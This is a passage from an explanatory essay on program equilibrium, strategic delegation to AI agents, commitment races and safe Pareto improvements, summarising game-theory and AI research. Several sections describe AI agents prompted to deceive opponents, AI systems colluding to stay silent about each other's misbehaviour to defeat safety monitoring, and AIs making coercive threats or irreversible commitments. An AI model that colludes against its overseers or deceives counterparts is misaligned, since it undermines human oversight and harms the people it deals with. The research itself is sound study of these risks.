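| **A always defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A cooperates with exact copies** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both players submit the copy-checking program, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's copy-checker defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by submitting a different program. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, but among these three programs the copy-checker never does worse than the defector and sometimes does better.

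In his setting, one computer receives and runs both programs, so there is no doubt that the program shown is the one used. But the computer doesn't have to carry out the chosen actions, so something else may have to make the players take them.

The idea extends to any game. Each player has a minimum that it can secure even if all the others work against it. Players can sustain any combination of strategies that gives everyone at least this minimum by all submitting the same program. The program plays the agreed strategies if all the texts match and otherwise punishes whoever submitted a different text. Game theorists had long known a similar result for repeated games, where players can punish cheating in later rounds, but with programs it also holds in a game played only once.

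### When promises depend on each other

Conditional promises can contradict one another. Kalai and colleagues describe two shops that each advertise a television at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by letting each commitment depend on the other side's commitment, but not on its final action. For example, each shop could post a price and a rule for responding to the other's posted price, so both final prices would be well defined.

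Lawyers can work in the same way. In another of their examples, a divorcing couple face a prisoner's dilemma, and each can hire a flexible lawyer, hire a tough one or represent themselves. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everybody else. A spouse never does worse with a flexible lawyer than with a tough one, and does better if the other spouse's lawyer is also flexible. Both spouses therefore hire flexible lawyers and cooperate.

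Some games need more than this. Suppose two firms are thinking of entering a market that has room for one. A firm that enters alone earns 10, two entrants earn 1 each, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. The fair solution is to toss a coin for the market, so that each firm earns 5 on average. Tennenholtz's programs can make random choices, but only independently, so sometimes both firms enter and sometimes neither does. If both enter with the same probability, they can't average more than about 2.8 each.

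Kalai and colleagues have the commitment devices run a lottery together. Each device specifies a lottery and picks a number between 0 and 1. If the devices specify the same lottery, they add the numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. A gets the market if the result is below one half, and B gets it otherwise. Neither firm can influence the odds as long as the other picks its number at random. If the devices specify different lotteries, both firms enter and get 1.

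With devices like these, Kalai and colleagues proved their commitment folk theorem. In any two-player game, voluntary commitments can support any pair of average payoffs that the players could reach together, as long as each player gets at least the minimum it can guarantee itself. "Voluntary" means that a player can always decline to commit and play the original game. The other side's device then has no information about what that player will do.

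### The same power supports lopsided deals

The firms' lottery doesn't have to be fair. If both devices specify a lottery that A wins 90% of the time, A averages 9 and B averages 1. B can't do better by switching its device to a fair lottery, because the two devices would no longer match and B would still get 1. So the lopsided lottery is also an equilibrium.

The same is true of the prisoner's dilemma. A could submit a program that cooperates 40% of the time if B's program always cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. B gets 1.2 on average by complying and at most 1 by refusing, so B complies, and A gets 4.2. If B's program would defect against any other program from A, then A can't gain by changing its program either.

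B could make the same demand of A. If both do, neither program finds the text it requires, so both defect and each player gets 1. This outcome resembles that of the bargaining agents whose tough limits left no price both could accept. Visibility lets principals enforce almost any division of the gains, but it doesn't determine which division they should choose.

A well-known standard program could help them choose, since each side would expect the other to submit it. Whoever wrote that program would then in effect decide how everyone splits the gains. It also matters which agents are available. The divorcing spouses could choose only between flexible and tough lawyers, and neither could hire one who demanded the larger share.

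### Cooperation without identical code

Tennenholtz's program is fragile, because an extra space in one text makes two otherwise identical programs defect. Two firms that wrote cooperative agents independently would almost certainly produce different texts, so their agents would defect against each other.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison of texts with a search for a mathematical proof. It describes a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Such a program can't be exploited if the proof system never proves anything false.

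Two of these programs will cooperate with each other if they search long enough, even though each cooperates only after finding proof that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. The theorem says that if one can prove that a statement is true if it has a proof, then one can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it had a proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists for the programs to find.

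*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a simpler approach based on simulation. Its program cooperates with some small probability, and otherwise simulates how the opponent would act against it and copies that action. The small probability stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. If it is 5%, a chain of simulations lasts 20 steps on average and always ends in cooperation, so both programs cooperate. An opponent that always defects gets 1.2 on average, instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. The program itself gets 0.95 against that opponent, slightly less than the 1 it would get by always defecting.

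In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) found programs of this kind that support a much wider range of outcomes. They also proved that unless the programs share a source of random numbers, simulation can't support every outcome that Tennenholtz's exact comparison can.

### Language models that write and read strategies

An AI agent built on a language model has no short source code that another program could analyse, and a rival could learn very little from its weights. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) suggest that agents should instead express their strategies as ordinary code, which language models can read well enough to respond to.

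Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models could predict a program's behavior from its code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs written by people for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the programs' descriptive names removed, and 84% with every label in the code scrambled.

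That accuracy is probably high enough to support cooperation. Suppose agents in the prisoner's dilemma above cooperate whenever they judge the other side's code to be cooperative, and each judgement is right 88% of the time. Two such agents average about 2.9 each, while an agent whose code always defects averages about 1.5 against one of them. Cooperative code does better than defecting code against such an agent as long as accuracy is above roughly 63%. However, the people who wrote these 239 programs weren't trying to fool a language model, and a firm that wanted to exploit a cooperative rival would be.

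Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play games against each other. In each of ten stages, an agent read its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one, which received the opponent's current code and played ten rounds. The researchers gave agents one of three goals: to maximise their score without deceiving or exploiting anyone, to maximise it using deception where that helped, or just to maximise it. They repeated each pairing ten times with two games. One was the prisoner's dilemma. In the other, players collect coins on a grid, and when a player takes a coin of the opponent's colour, the opponent loses two points.

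All three types generally scored best against the cooperative agents, which lost only a moderate amount to exploitation. The deceptive agents didn't substantially outperform their opponents. The researchers also calculated which types would spread if successful ones became more common. In the coin game the plain score-maximisers took over, and in the prisoner's dilemma a cooperative population and a deceptive one were both stable.

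It isn't clear how much the visible code contributed to cooperation. The agents' programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, when they relied instead on the opponent's past moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple programs that reciprocate cooperation. Since every program played ten rounds, agents could reward and punish each other without reading each other's code.

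### Strategies written in plain language

Writing programs that can analyse arbitrary code is hard. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs could read each other's source code, but the top three finishers ignored it and played randomly. In his own game, each player writes a strategy in prose, which is much closer than code to an AI agent's prompt, and a language model determines what that strategy implies.

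One player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally or keeps them all, after the model has read both strategies. Every strategy plays both roles against every strategy, including itself. Glass entered nine strategies, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. Five of them show the pattern:

| Strategy | Whom it shares with | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | anyone who would share with it | 59.1 |
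| Cooperation coalition | cooperators, except those who also share with takers | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | anyone who would share with an unconditional sharer | 57.7 |
| Generous | everyone | 48.1 |
| Selfish | no one | 40.4 |

Selfish did worst because all the others except Generous refused to share with it. Generous did badly because it also shared with strategies that took from it. When other models judged the same pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Opus on 79 of the 81 decisions and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78, so different models can read a strategy nearly the same way.

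Cooperation depended on the judge, however. When Mirror meets Mirror, sharing and taking both fit the rule "share if the other would share with me", and the judge chose sharing. An entirely selfish population is also still a Nash equilibrium, because a newcomer would find nobody who shared.

Even the cooperative strategies differ in whom they punish. The coalition takes from Generous because it helps takers, and Chivalry takes from the coalition because it mistreats Generous. In a simulation where successful strategies spread, about 80% of 2,000 random starting populations ended with the coalition's norm and no unconditional sharers. The rest ended with Chivalry's norm, under which the unconditional sharers survived.

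The gains from sharing come entirely from how Glass scores the game. He assumes that each extra unit is worth less than the last, so a player gains about five times as much from receiving half as it loses by sharing. A firm that cares only about money would gain nothing from cooperating, because two rounds of sharing bring in the same 60 units as two rounds of taking. The judge also applied each strategy faithfully, whereas a real principal might show one text and run another.

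### How much does each side have to see?

Most firms will reveal only part of an agent. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) varied how much programs know about each other. They used eight small programs instead of language models and worked out what each pair would do in a prisoner's dilemma. Nearly all of these outcomes were proved and checked by computer. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got −1.

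With full visibility, the equilibria fell into three groups. Both players always cooperated in the first, both cooperated 61% of the time and averaged a payoff of 1.5 each in the second, and both always defected in the third. But when the researchers simulated populations in which successful programs became more common, every population reached full cooperation. The most important program, which defects unless it can prove its opponent will cooperate, appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

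Duclaux and colleagues proved that a program that cooperates unless it can prove its opponent will defect always loses to one that cooperates only if it can prove its opponent will cooperate. An agent that cooperates by default can therefore be exploited even if it has read its opponent's code.

They then gave each program only a set of probabilities about which opponent it faced. They measured visibility by how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity these probabilities removed. A program cooperated only if the probability of facing an opponent it would cooperate with reached a set threshold, which reflected the program's caution.

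Cooperation appeared suddenly as visibility rose. When programs required a probability of 80%, every equilibrium at a visibility of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50% needed a visibility of 0.14, or 0.07 when the information came from the programs' text instead of their behaviour. Programs that required certainty needed full visibility. The exact thresholds are specific to these eight programs, but they suggest that a small improvement in inspection could sometimes increase cooperation a lot.

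Some kinds of information don't help at all. Suppose each player can replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player likes. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a test that an agent can tell apart from a real deal. They proved that, unless players choose their programs at random, the only equilibrium outcomes in this case are those of the original game without visible programs. Katz's theorem for hidden contracts is much the same.

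Duclaux and colleagues are more worried than hopeful about cooperation. Some safety methods rely on one AI system to report another's misbehaviour, and two systems that can read each other might agree to stay silent. The researchers therefore suggest controlling what AI agents can learn about one another. Buyers in the quantity market would want the same controls, since agents that can read each other's code could keep the price at $70.

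### An AI that cannot defect

The agents in these studies mostly cooperate on conditions. By contrast, the moral AI in Ao and Wu's model cannot defect against anyone.

In Ao and Wu's model, random pairs of people play a prisoner's dilemma through AI agents. Some people are selfish, and others are conditional cooperators, who want to cooperate if the other person will too. Nobody can see which type the other person is. Each person chooses either a moral AI or an unrestricted one, sees the other's choice, and then acts. In their example, which uses the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 from above, conditional cooperators get an extra 3 in satisfaction when both sides cooperate. They therefore value mutual cooperation at 6 and prefer it to exploiting someone for 5.

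Without moral AI, conditional cooperators cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population. If they make up 40%, the risk of meeting a selfish person is too high, so everyone defects and gets a payoff of 1.

Moral AI changes this. At 40%, seven in ten conditional cooperators adopt it. The others keep an unrestricted AI but cooperate whenever they meet a moral one. Selfish people never adopt moral AI and always defect. The table shows each group's average earnings as the population changes, leaving out the extra satisfaction.

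| Conditional cooperators in the population | How many of them use moral AI | Conditional cooperators earn | Selfish people earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | none | 1 | 1 |

At first, both groups earn more than they would without moral AI. But selfish people gain more, because they get 5 from every moral AI they meet. Ao and Wu assume that the type of person who earns more becomes more common. Conditional cooperators therefore become rarer, so a moral AI is less likely to meet someone who will return its cooperation. Adoption falls to zero once conditional cooperators make up only a sixth of the population.

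At that point everyone defects and earns 1 again, so the share of conditional cooperators stops falling, but it doesn't recover. Without moral AI, everyone would have defected and earned 1 from the start, and conditional cooperators would still be 40% of the population.

How soon this would matter depends on how fast people's preferences respond to earnings. If the types are people with settled characters, the change might take generations, and other things would surely happen first. It could be much quicker if they are firms that copy their most profitable competitors. The model also leaves out reputation, which would help people avoid those who had exploited a moral AI before.

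### Poor visibility, occasional failures and refusing to deal

Ao and Wu also study what happens when people don't always see which AI the other side uses. Moral AI is then less useful, because it still has to cooperate but gets less cooperation in return. People therefore abandon it sooner, which protects the remaining conditional cooperators. If each person sees the other's AI half the time, adoption ends when conditional cooperators fall to a third of the population instead of a sixth.

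Occasional failures have the opposite effect because they can make moral AI more attractive to its users. If the restriction fails 20% of the time, people use moral AI for longer, and the decline continues until conditional cooperators are about 14% of the population.

The right to refuse a partner can stop the decline. In one equilibrium, everyone uses moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Selfish people adopt it too, because otherwise nobody would deal with them. Everyone earns 3, so neither type spreads at the other's expense.

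In other equilibria, selfish people still earn more, sometimes in populations where nobody would have used moral AI without the right to refuse. For example, if each side gets 0.5 from walking away, such equilibria exist even when only about 8% to 17% of the population are conditional cooperators.

Refusal works by making the moral AI's cooperation conditional. The flexible divorce lawyers already had this protection because they cooperated only with each other, and Glass's Generous strategy did badly because it lacked it. A principal who wants to commit to cooperation should therefore prefer an agent that visibly cooperates with agents like itself and defects against the rest. Such an agent is harder to build because it has to recognise similar agents. It is also harder to check because the other side has to verify the whole rule instead of a single prohibition.

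## Will visible agents start a race to build tougher ones, and what could stop it?

An owner who sees that a rival has hired a tough manager will usually want to change its own manager's contract, and the rival may then want to respond. In a delegation race, these responses leave both principals worse off. How far the race goes depends largely on how much a principal loses by adding each extra bit of toughness.

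### Races that stop and races that don't

In the quantity market, if B's manager acts as if a unit costs m dollars, A's owner earns the most with a manager who acts as if it costs 35 − m/4 dollars. Suppose both managers start by acting on the true cost of $40, and the owners then take turns choosing the best reply to each other's manager.

| | A's manager acts on | B's manager acts on | A's profit | B's profit |
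|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $40 | $40 | $400 | $400 |
| A moves | $25 | $40 | $450 | $225 |
| B replies | $25 | $28.75 | $295 | $253 |
| A replies | $27.81 | $28.75 | $297 | $286 |
| Eventually | $28 | $28 | $288 | $288 |

The first two moves cause almost all the damage, because after B's first reply each change is a quarter of the size of the one before, and the owners soon settle at $28. A's second move makes its manager a little softer. Once B is tough, A sells fewer units, so it gains less from the higher price it would get by making B retreat.

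Patience has no such stopping point, since each principal's best reply in Rubinstein's bargaining model is always the highest setting available. Toughness in a manager does have one, because a tough manager actually makes too many units. With B's output fixed, a manager who acts on $28 costs A $36, and one who acts on $16 costs A $144. Doubling the distortion quadruples the cost but only roughly doubles what A gains when B cuts its output. A patient agent settles in the first round and never has to wait, so its principal gets a larger share without losing anything in return. Principals are therefore most likely to push a trait to its limit when the agent never has to act on it.

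A race that stops can still do more harm than one that continues. The patient agents split the money about evenly, as they would have at the start, while the owners each lose $112. In the simple version of Rasmusen's model, more toughness wins a bigger share but makes a breakdown more likely, and the best reply to a toughness of t is √t − t. If one side starts at 0.01, the replies are 0.09, 0.21 and then about 0.25, where they settle and half of all negotiations fail.

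These sequences assume that principals look only one move ahead. Suppose instead that A's owner expects B to respond to a tough manager by adopting the $28 contract in the next round and keeping it. A would gain $50 for one round and lose $112 in every later one, so A should not choose a tough manager unless a dollar next round is worth less than about 31 cents today. Owners who meet repeatedly and can see each other's contracts might therefore never start the race.

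### Racing to be first

Price limits instead create a race to bind agents first. In the machine example, a principal who sees the other's tough limit does best to set an honest one, so toughness doesn't escalate. But each principal would rather set the tough limit first and leave the other to respond.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that AI systems could get caught in such a competition with far more at stake. The argument applies to agents that choose purely by expected consequences, regardless of how their options arose. Such an agent makes a threat whenever it expects the victim to give in, and it gives in to any threat it believes, however unfair, unless it has a reputation to protect. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the others do, so each agent has a reason to commit quickly.

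"First" here refers to what each side knows rather than when it acts. A commitment made on Monday doesn't influence someone who commits on Tuesday without having heard about it. Each side therefore has a reason to commit while it knows little about the other, although both would do better if they learned more and thought longer before committing.

Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that commit early to punishing anyone who bullies them, but define bullying differently. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. That solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

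The two standards can produce very different splits. Suppose A and B are dividing $100, but B has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side two-thirds of its maximum, or about $67 for A and $33 for B. If each side commits to the standard that favours it, A demands $67 and B demands $50, which is more than the $100 available, and each regards the other as the bully.

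One objection is that people rarely make ruinous threats, so AI systems might not either. Kokotajlo replies that a person can hardly make a lifelong commitment at will, while an AI system might only have to change its code to make one. Others may also find an AI system's commitment easier to believe, and some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against. Kokotajlo made these claims tentatively and was not sure the problem is big.

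People who can commit first don't necessarily demand as much as possible. The responders in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment typically asked for about half, though firms may be less generous.

### What happens when agents are quick to change?

A company may take months to replace a manager's pay plan, but it can rewrite an agent's prompt in a minute. Rivals could therefore respond to each other's changes as many times in an afternoon as they used to over several years.

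A prompt that its owner can rewrite in a minute makes it easier to respond to a rival's tougher agent, but it doesn't commit the owner to anything, so speed alone doesn't win a commitment race. The advantage goes to the principal who first becomes unable to change its agent's limit, for example by putting the limit in attested software or placing a deposit in escrow. Reliable locks of this kind make it worthwhile to go first.

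Locks are dangerous if the other side takes time to notice them. An April 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out, as with Schelling's crossing letters.

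How often this happens depends on how long checking takes relative to the period in which the two sides might commit. Suppose each side picks a random moment within an hour to commit, and drops its plan if it has already seen the other's commitment.

| Time needed to check a commitment | Chance that both sides commit |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3% |
| 5 minutes | 16% |
| 30 minutes | 75% |

If AI made both committing and checking ten times faster, the chances of a collision would stay the same, but they would rise if only committing became faster. An attested price limit takes milliseconds to check, but an auditor might need days to read an agent's whole configuration. Principals who want to avoid a collision should use commitments that the other side can check quickly.

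### How can a principal avoid having to give in?

A principal can refuse to look at the other side's agent before making its own commitment. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, originally argued that an AI could resist pressure by committing before it simulated the other side, and that an opponent who knew this would gain nothing by committing early. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and retreated to the weaker claim that the proposed solution can stop a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster.

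Two principals who both commit without looking may choose incompatible limits and lose the sale, as in the machine example.

Another response is to look at the other side's demand but make greed unprofitable. Suppose two sides are dividing $10 and one of them considers $5 fair. It can have its agent accept a demand for $6 slightly less than five times in six, so that the demand brings in less than $5 on average. This also limits the damage when both sides are sincere but disagree about what is fair. If B's agent treated A's demand for $67 this way, they would reach a deal almost 75% of the time, instead of never.

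The rule has to be visible and permanent, because once the demand has arrived, the principal would rather take $4 than nothing. Even then, an opponent who committed to demanding $6 before learning about the rule will keep demanding it, although this is no longer profitable, and both sides will lose some deals.

Conditional commitments avoid some of these losses. A seller could bind its agent to a minimum of $84 unless the buyer has already committed, in which case the agent may accept any price above $60. If the buyer's commitment has a similar exception, whoever commits second gives way and the sale goes through.

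The two sides then have to agree on who came first. A shared register could record the time of each commitment and keep it provisional for a while, so that the later side can withdraw. The register would still reward whoever registered first, and principals could get around it by binding themselves elsewhere.

Finally, a principal can refuse to deal with anyone whose agent makes unconditional demands. A retailer with ten suppliers loses little by refusing one of them, but a supplier with one large customer would lose much more. Even when refusing is easy, it may not be enough. Ao and Wu found that the right to refuse a partner protected users of cooperative AI in some equilibria but not in others.

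### Commitments that backfire

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, calls the power to commit "dual-use" because anything that makes promises believable can also make threats believable. For example, a ransomware victim whose files are already locked benefits if the hacker can credibly promise to restore them after payment, but that credibility also makes the attack more profitable.

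Commitments can also hurt the side that makes them. One example in the report is the restaurant chain Red Lobster, whose "Endless Shrimp" offer committed it to serving customers who could eat more in response to the deal. Some people blamed the offer for the chain's bankruptcy.

The more serious danger is that a commitment will take effect by mistake. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. A system like this deters an attack because nobody can easily call it off, but that would also make a false alarm catastrophic. Principals have a similar reason to hand decisions to AI agents, since a commitment may be credible only if no human can intervene. In a network of agents, one mistaken commitment could also trigger others.

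The report recommends keeping humans involved in high-stakes decisions, but its own example shows that this doesn't always prevent mistakes. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system and chose to trust it.

It also suggests agents that can renegotiate their commitments fairly when circumstances change, and identifiers that let agents develop reputations. A reputation for carrying out threats is hard to build, so reputations might help cooperation more than extortion. Renegotiation is harder to reconcile with strategic delegation, because a seller who knows that the buyer's agent can reopen its price limit has less reason to respect that limit. In ordinary negotiations, an expiry date on the commitment may be a better safeguard, as long as it falls after the agent has answered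 the final offer.

### Changing the game in which principals choose agents

More obedient agents would not solve the problem. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) proves that principals can end up arbitrarily far from the best outcome available to them even if every agent shares its principal's preferences and pursues them perfectly. The owners in the quantity market are in a similar position, since their managers do exactly what the contracts reward.

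In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026) therefore propose intervening earlier, when principals choose their agents. In their example, two firms, Player 1 and Player 2, negotiate a contract through AI agents. Each firm can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and Player 2 can also give its agent a market-price tool that improves its bargaining position. Each cell gives Player 1's payoff and then Player 2's, after subtracting the cost of the agents.

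| | Player 1: strong model | Player 1: cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 2: strong model** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Player 2: cheap model** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **Player 2: strong model and tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Player 2: cheap model and tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Player 1 does better with the cheap model whatever Player 2 chooses, and Player 2 always does best with the cheap model and the tool. They end up with 3.90 each, but would have got 3.91 and 4.23 if both had used strong models without the tool.

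A platform that hosts the negotiation could ban the tool. Both firms would then choose cheap models and get payoffs of 4.62 and 3.85, raising their total from 7.80 to 8.47. But Player 2 would get slightly less, so it would have reason to oppose the ban or get around it. The platform would have to ban the cheap models as well to reach payoffs of 3.91 and 4.23. Madmon and Tennenholtz also warn that bans on legitimate tools can discourage innovation.

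Payments are more flexible, and the platform may never have to make them. In another of their examples, two firms must choose between ordinary language and a structured format for their agents' messages. If both choose language, the first firm gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose the structured format, these payoffs are reversed, and if their choices differ, each gets −2. The platform promises a bonus of 8 to any firm that chooses language when the other doesn't. Each firm then does better with language whatever the other chooses, so both choose it and neither earns the bonus. The promise therefore also determines which firm gets 5. This works only if the firms believe the platform would pay.

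A penalty could stop the managers' race in the same way. An owner can gain at most $50 by being the only one with a tough manager, so a fine of more than $50 for hiring one would keep both managers working from the true cost, and neither owner would ever pay it. The authority would have to read the contracts and recognise a tough one, which is much harder with prompts than with pay formulas.

A platform can also toss a coin and recommend either language or the structured format to both firms. Neither firm gains by ignoring the advice, and each gets 4 on average. This is fairer than the bonus, but it works only because the firms want to match each other. An owner in the quantity market would not give up a tough manager on a recommendation alone.

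The platform can also control information. Madmon and Tennenholtz describe developers who must tune their agents to a user preference that only the platform can observe. The platform wants the agents to differ, so it sends each developer a slightly different recommendation, with errors that tend to offset each other. The agents then vary but still suit the user on average. In a delegation race, the obvious rule is secrecy. By Katz's argument, hiding the managers' contracts would return both owners to $400, but it would also hide contracts that commit firms to cooperate.

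### A test on bargaining data

Madmon and Tennenholtz also applied their approach to results from GLEE, a benchmark in which language models bargain with each other under many conditions. They used the average payoffs for each pair of models to define a game in which two principals, Alice and Bob, each choose one of 13 models. In the only equilibrium, Alice chooses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Bob chooses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their payoffs add up to about 0.073.

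| Intervention | Total payoff compared with no intervention |
|---|---|
| Only Gemini models allowed, except Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11% higher |
| Recommended pairs of models, with vouchers for following the advice | 30% higher |
| The same, after subtracting the cost of the vouchers | about 20% higher |

The exception for Gemini 1.5 Flash matters because allowing that model creates a second equilibrium, in which both principals choose it and together do worse than with no restriction. A platform that chose its permitted models without such detailed data could easily leave principals worse off.

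The test uses real negotiations between models but hypothetical principals, so it doesn't show whether people would choose the equilibrium models or follow the recommendations. The models are also old, and a platform would have to recalculate its advice whenever a new one came out. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that intervention can do more harm than good, and call for research into when it is justified.

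### Paying a rival to hold back

Principals can also make payments without a platform. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study a leader who commits both to an action and to payments that depend on the outcome. A computer can find the leader's best commitment quickly when there are two players, but the problem can become very hard with more.

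Suppose the owners in the quantity market can choose only between ordinary managers, who act on a cost of $40, and tough managers, who act on a cost of $28. A's owner could commit to an ordinary manager and promise B slightly more than $48 if B's owner hires one too. B would then earn slightly more than the $448 it would get with a tough manager. A would keep just under $352, compared with $288 if both had tough managers.

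The weakness is that B gains much more than A, so each owner would rather wait for the other to make the promise. A competition authority would also probably object if one firm paid another to sell less.

### Keeping the bargaining the same but making failure cheaper

These remedies require someone to predict how the principals will behave, or to decide what a good outcome is. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studies changes that require neither. The principals jointly give their agents new instructions, which may rule out some actions and make the agents value outcomes differently from their principals. Such a change is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves no principal worse off, however the agents would have played the original game.

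Suppose the firms in the machine example have a preliminary agreement, so if both agents insist on their tough limits, a lawsuit follows and costs each firm $20.

| | Buyer's agent is honest | Buyer's agent is tough |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller's agent is honest** | $20, $20 | $8, $32 |
| **Seller's agent is tough** | $32, $8 | −$20, −$20 |

In one equilibrium, each agent is tough 30% of the time. The firms go to court 9% of the time, and each expects to gain $16.40.

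Now suppose the firms find an arbitrator who would settle the dispute for $5 each. If they simply agree to use the arbitrator, a breakdown costs them less, and in the corresponding equilibrium each agent is tough 48% of the time. Disputes become more than twice as common, so each firm expects only $14.24, less than it did without the arbitrator.

The firms can safely commit to arbitration if their agents keep treating a breakdown as a $20 loss. The agents then face the same choices as before, so they should behave the same way. Disputes still occur 9% of the time but cost $5 instead of $20, which raises each firm's expected gain to $17.75.

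The firms don't have to know these percentages. If the seller's agent would always have been tough and the buyer's always honest, nothing changes, so nobody loses. Neither side has to accept the other's idea of a fair price, something Kokotajlo's two AI systems could not do. As *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) points out, Oesterheld and Conitzer judge an improvement by the principals' preferences, which may have little to do with the preferences their agents act on.

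The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a related defense against extortion called a surrogate goal. A principal gives its agent a new goal that the agent cares about slightly more than the original one. An extortionist should then threaten the new goal, and the principal loses little if the extortionist carries out the threat. The agent should still concede as much as before, so the extortionist has no reason to object.

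### Where do the gains come from?

In the machine example, the gains come from replacing a lawsuit with arbitration, but other games have no such obvious saving. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, under certain assumptions, finding a safe improvement is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, find more improvements by letting players pay each other. The players choose "tokens", symbols with no effect by themselves, after committing to an action and a payment for each combination of tokens.

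In one example, two drivers can dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9. If one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1, and if both swerve, each gets 3. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would never choose this without being paid, but it produces the highest total, so the drivers can use it to finance better outcomes for both:

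| Tokens chosen | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Because the same formula applies to every payoff, the drivers have the same strategic reasons to dare or swerve as before. Nobody loses in any of the four cases.

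If the game has no spare gains of this kind, the players may be able to sell their risk to an outsider. Suppose conceding is impossible. The drivers' payoffs then total −18 if both dare and 6 otherwise. They agree always to take an outcome worth 6 and to use payments to give each driver the payoff that their tokens would have produced. If both tokens are "dare", this leaves 24 to give away, and the drivers can sell the right to it in advance. A buyer who expects each driver to choose "dare" one time in six would pay up to two-thirds of a point, which the drivers share whatever happens.

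The buyer must have no influence over the tokens, and the drivers must not try to raise the price by committing to "dare" before the sale. The scheme also requires a way to value the outcomes in money.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) tested several methods, but not the sale to an outsider, on 50,000 random games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Letting players pay each other, or commit to destroying some of their own gains, made safe improvements substantially more common and larger. But when several improvements were available, payments also tended to give the players more to disagree about, so the search for an agreement that favours neither side can lead to another negotiation.

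### Why might principals reject a safe improvement?

In the machine example, each firm would be tempted to cheat. If the buyer's agent is tough 30% of the time, the seller could secretly tell its own agent that a breakdown costs only $5. The agent would then always be tough, raising the seller's expected payoff from $17.75 to $20.90. The buyer therefore must be able to verify that the seller's agent still treats a breakdown as a $20 loss, which is harder with a language model than checking a price limit.

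Even without cheating, a principal who expects failure to do little harm may choose a tougher agent from the start. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers preventing this by requiring a principal to make the same demands it would have made if the other side had refused to take part. Checking this would require knowing what the principal would have done in a situation that never arose.

Agents that can read each other's code might manage this. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that renegotiate when their original choices would clash, to reach an outcome better for both. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, each side prefers to use such a program under certain assumptions, including that the other won't punish it for taking part. The Center's researchers are still examining how far these assumptions hold, especially when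 one side commits before the other.

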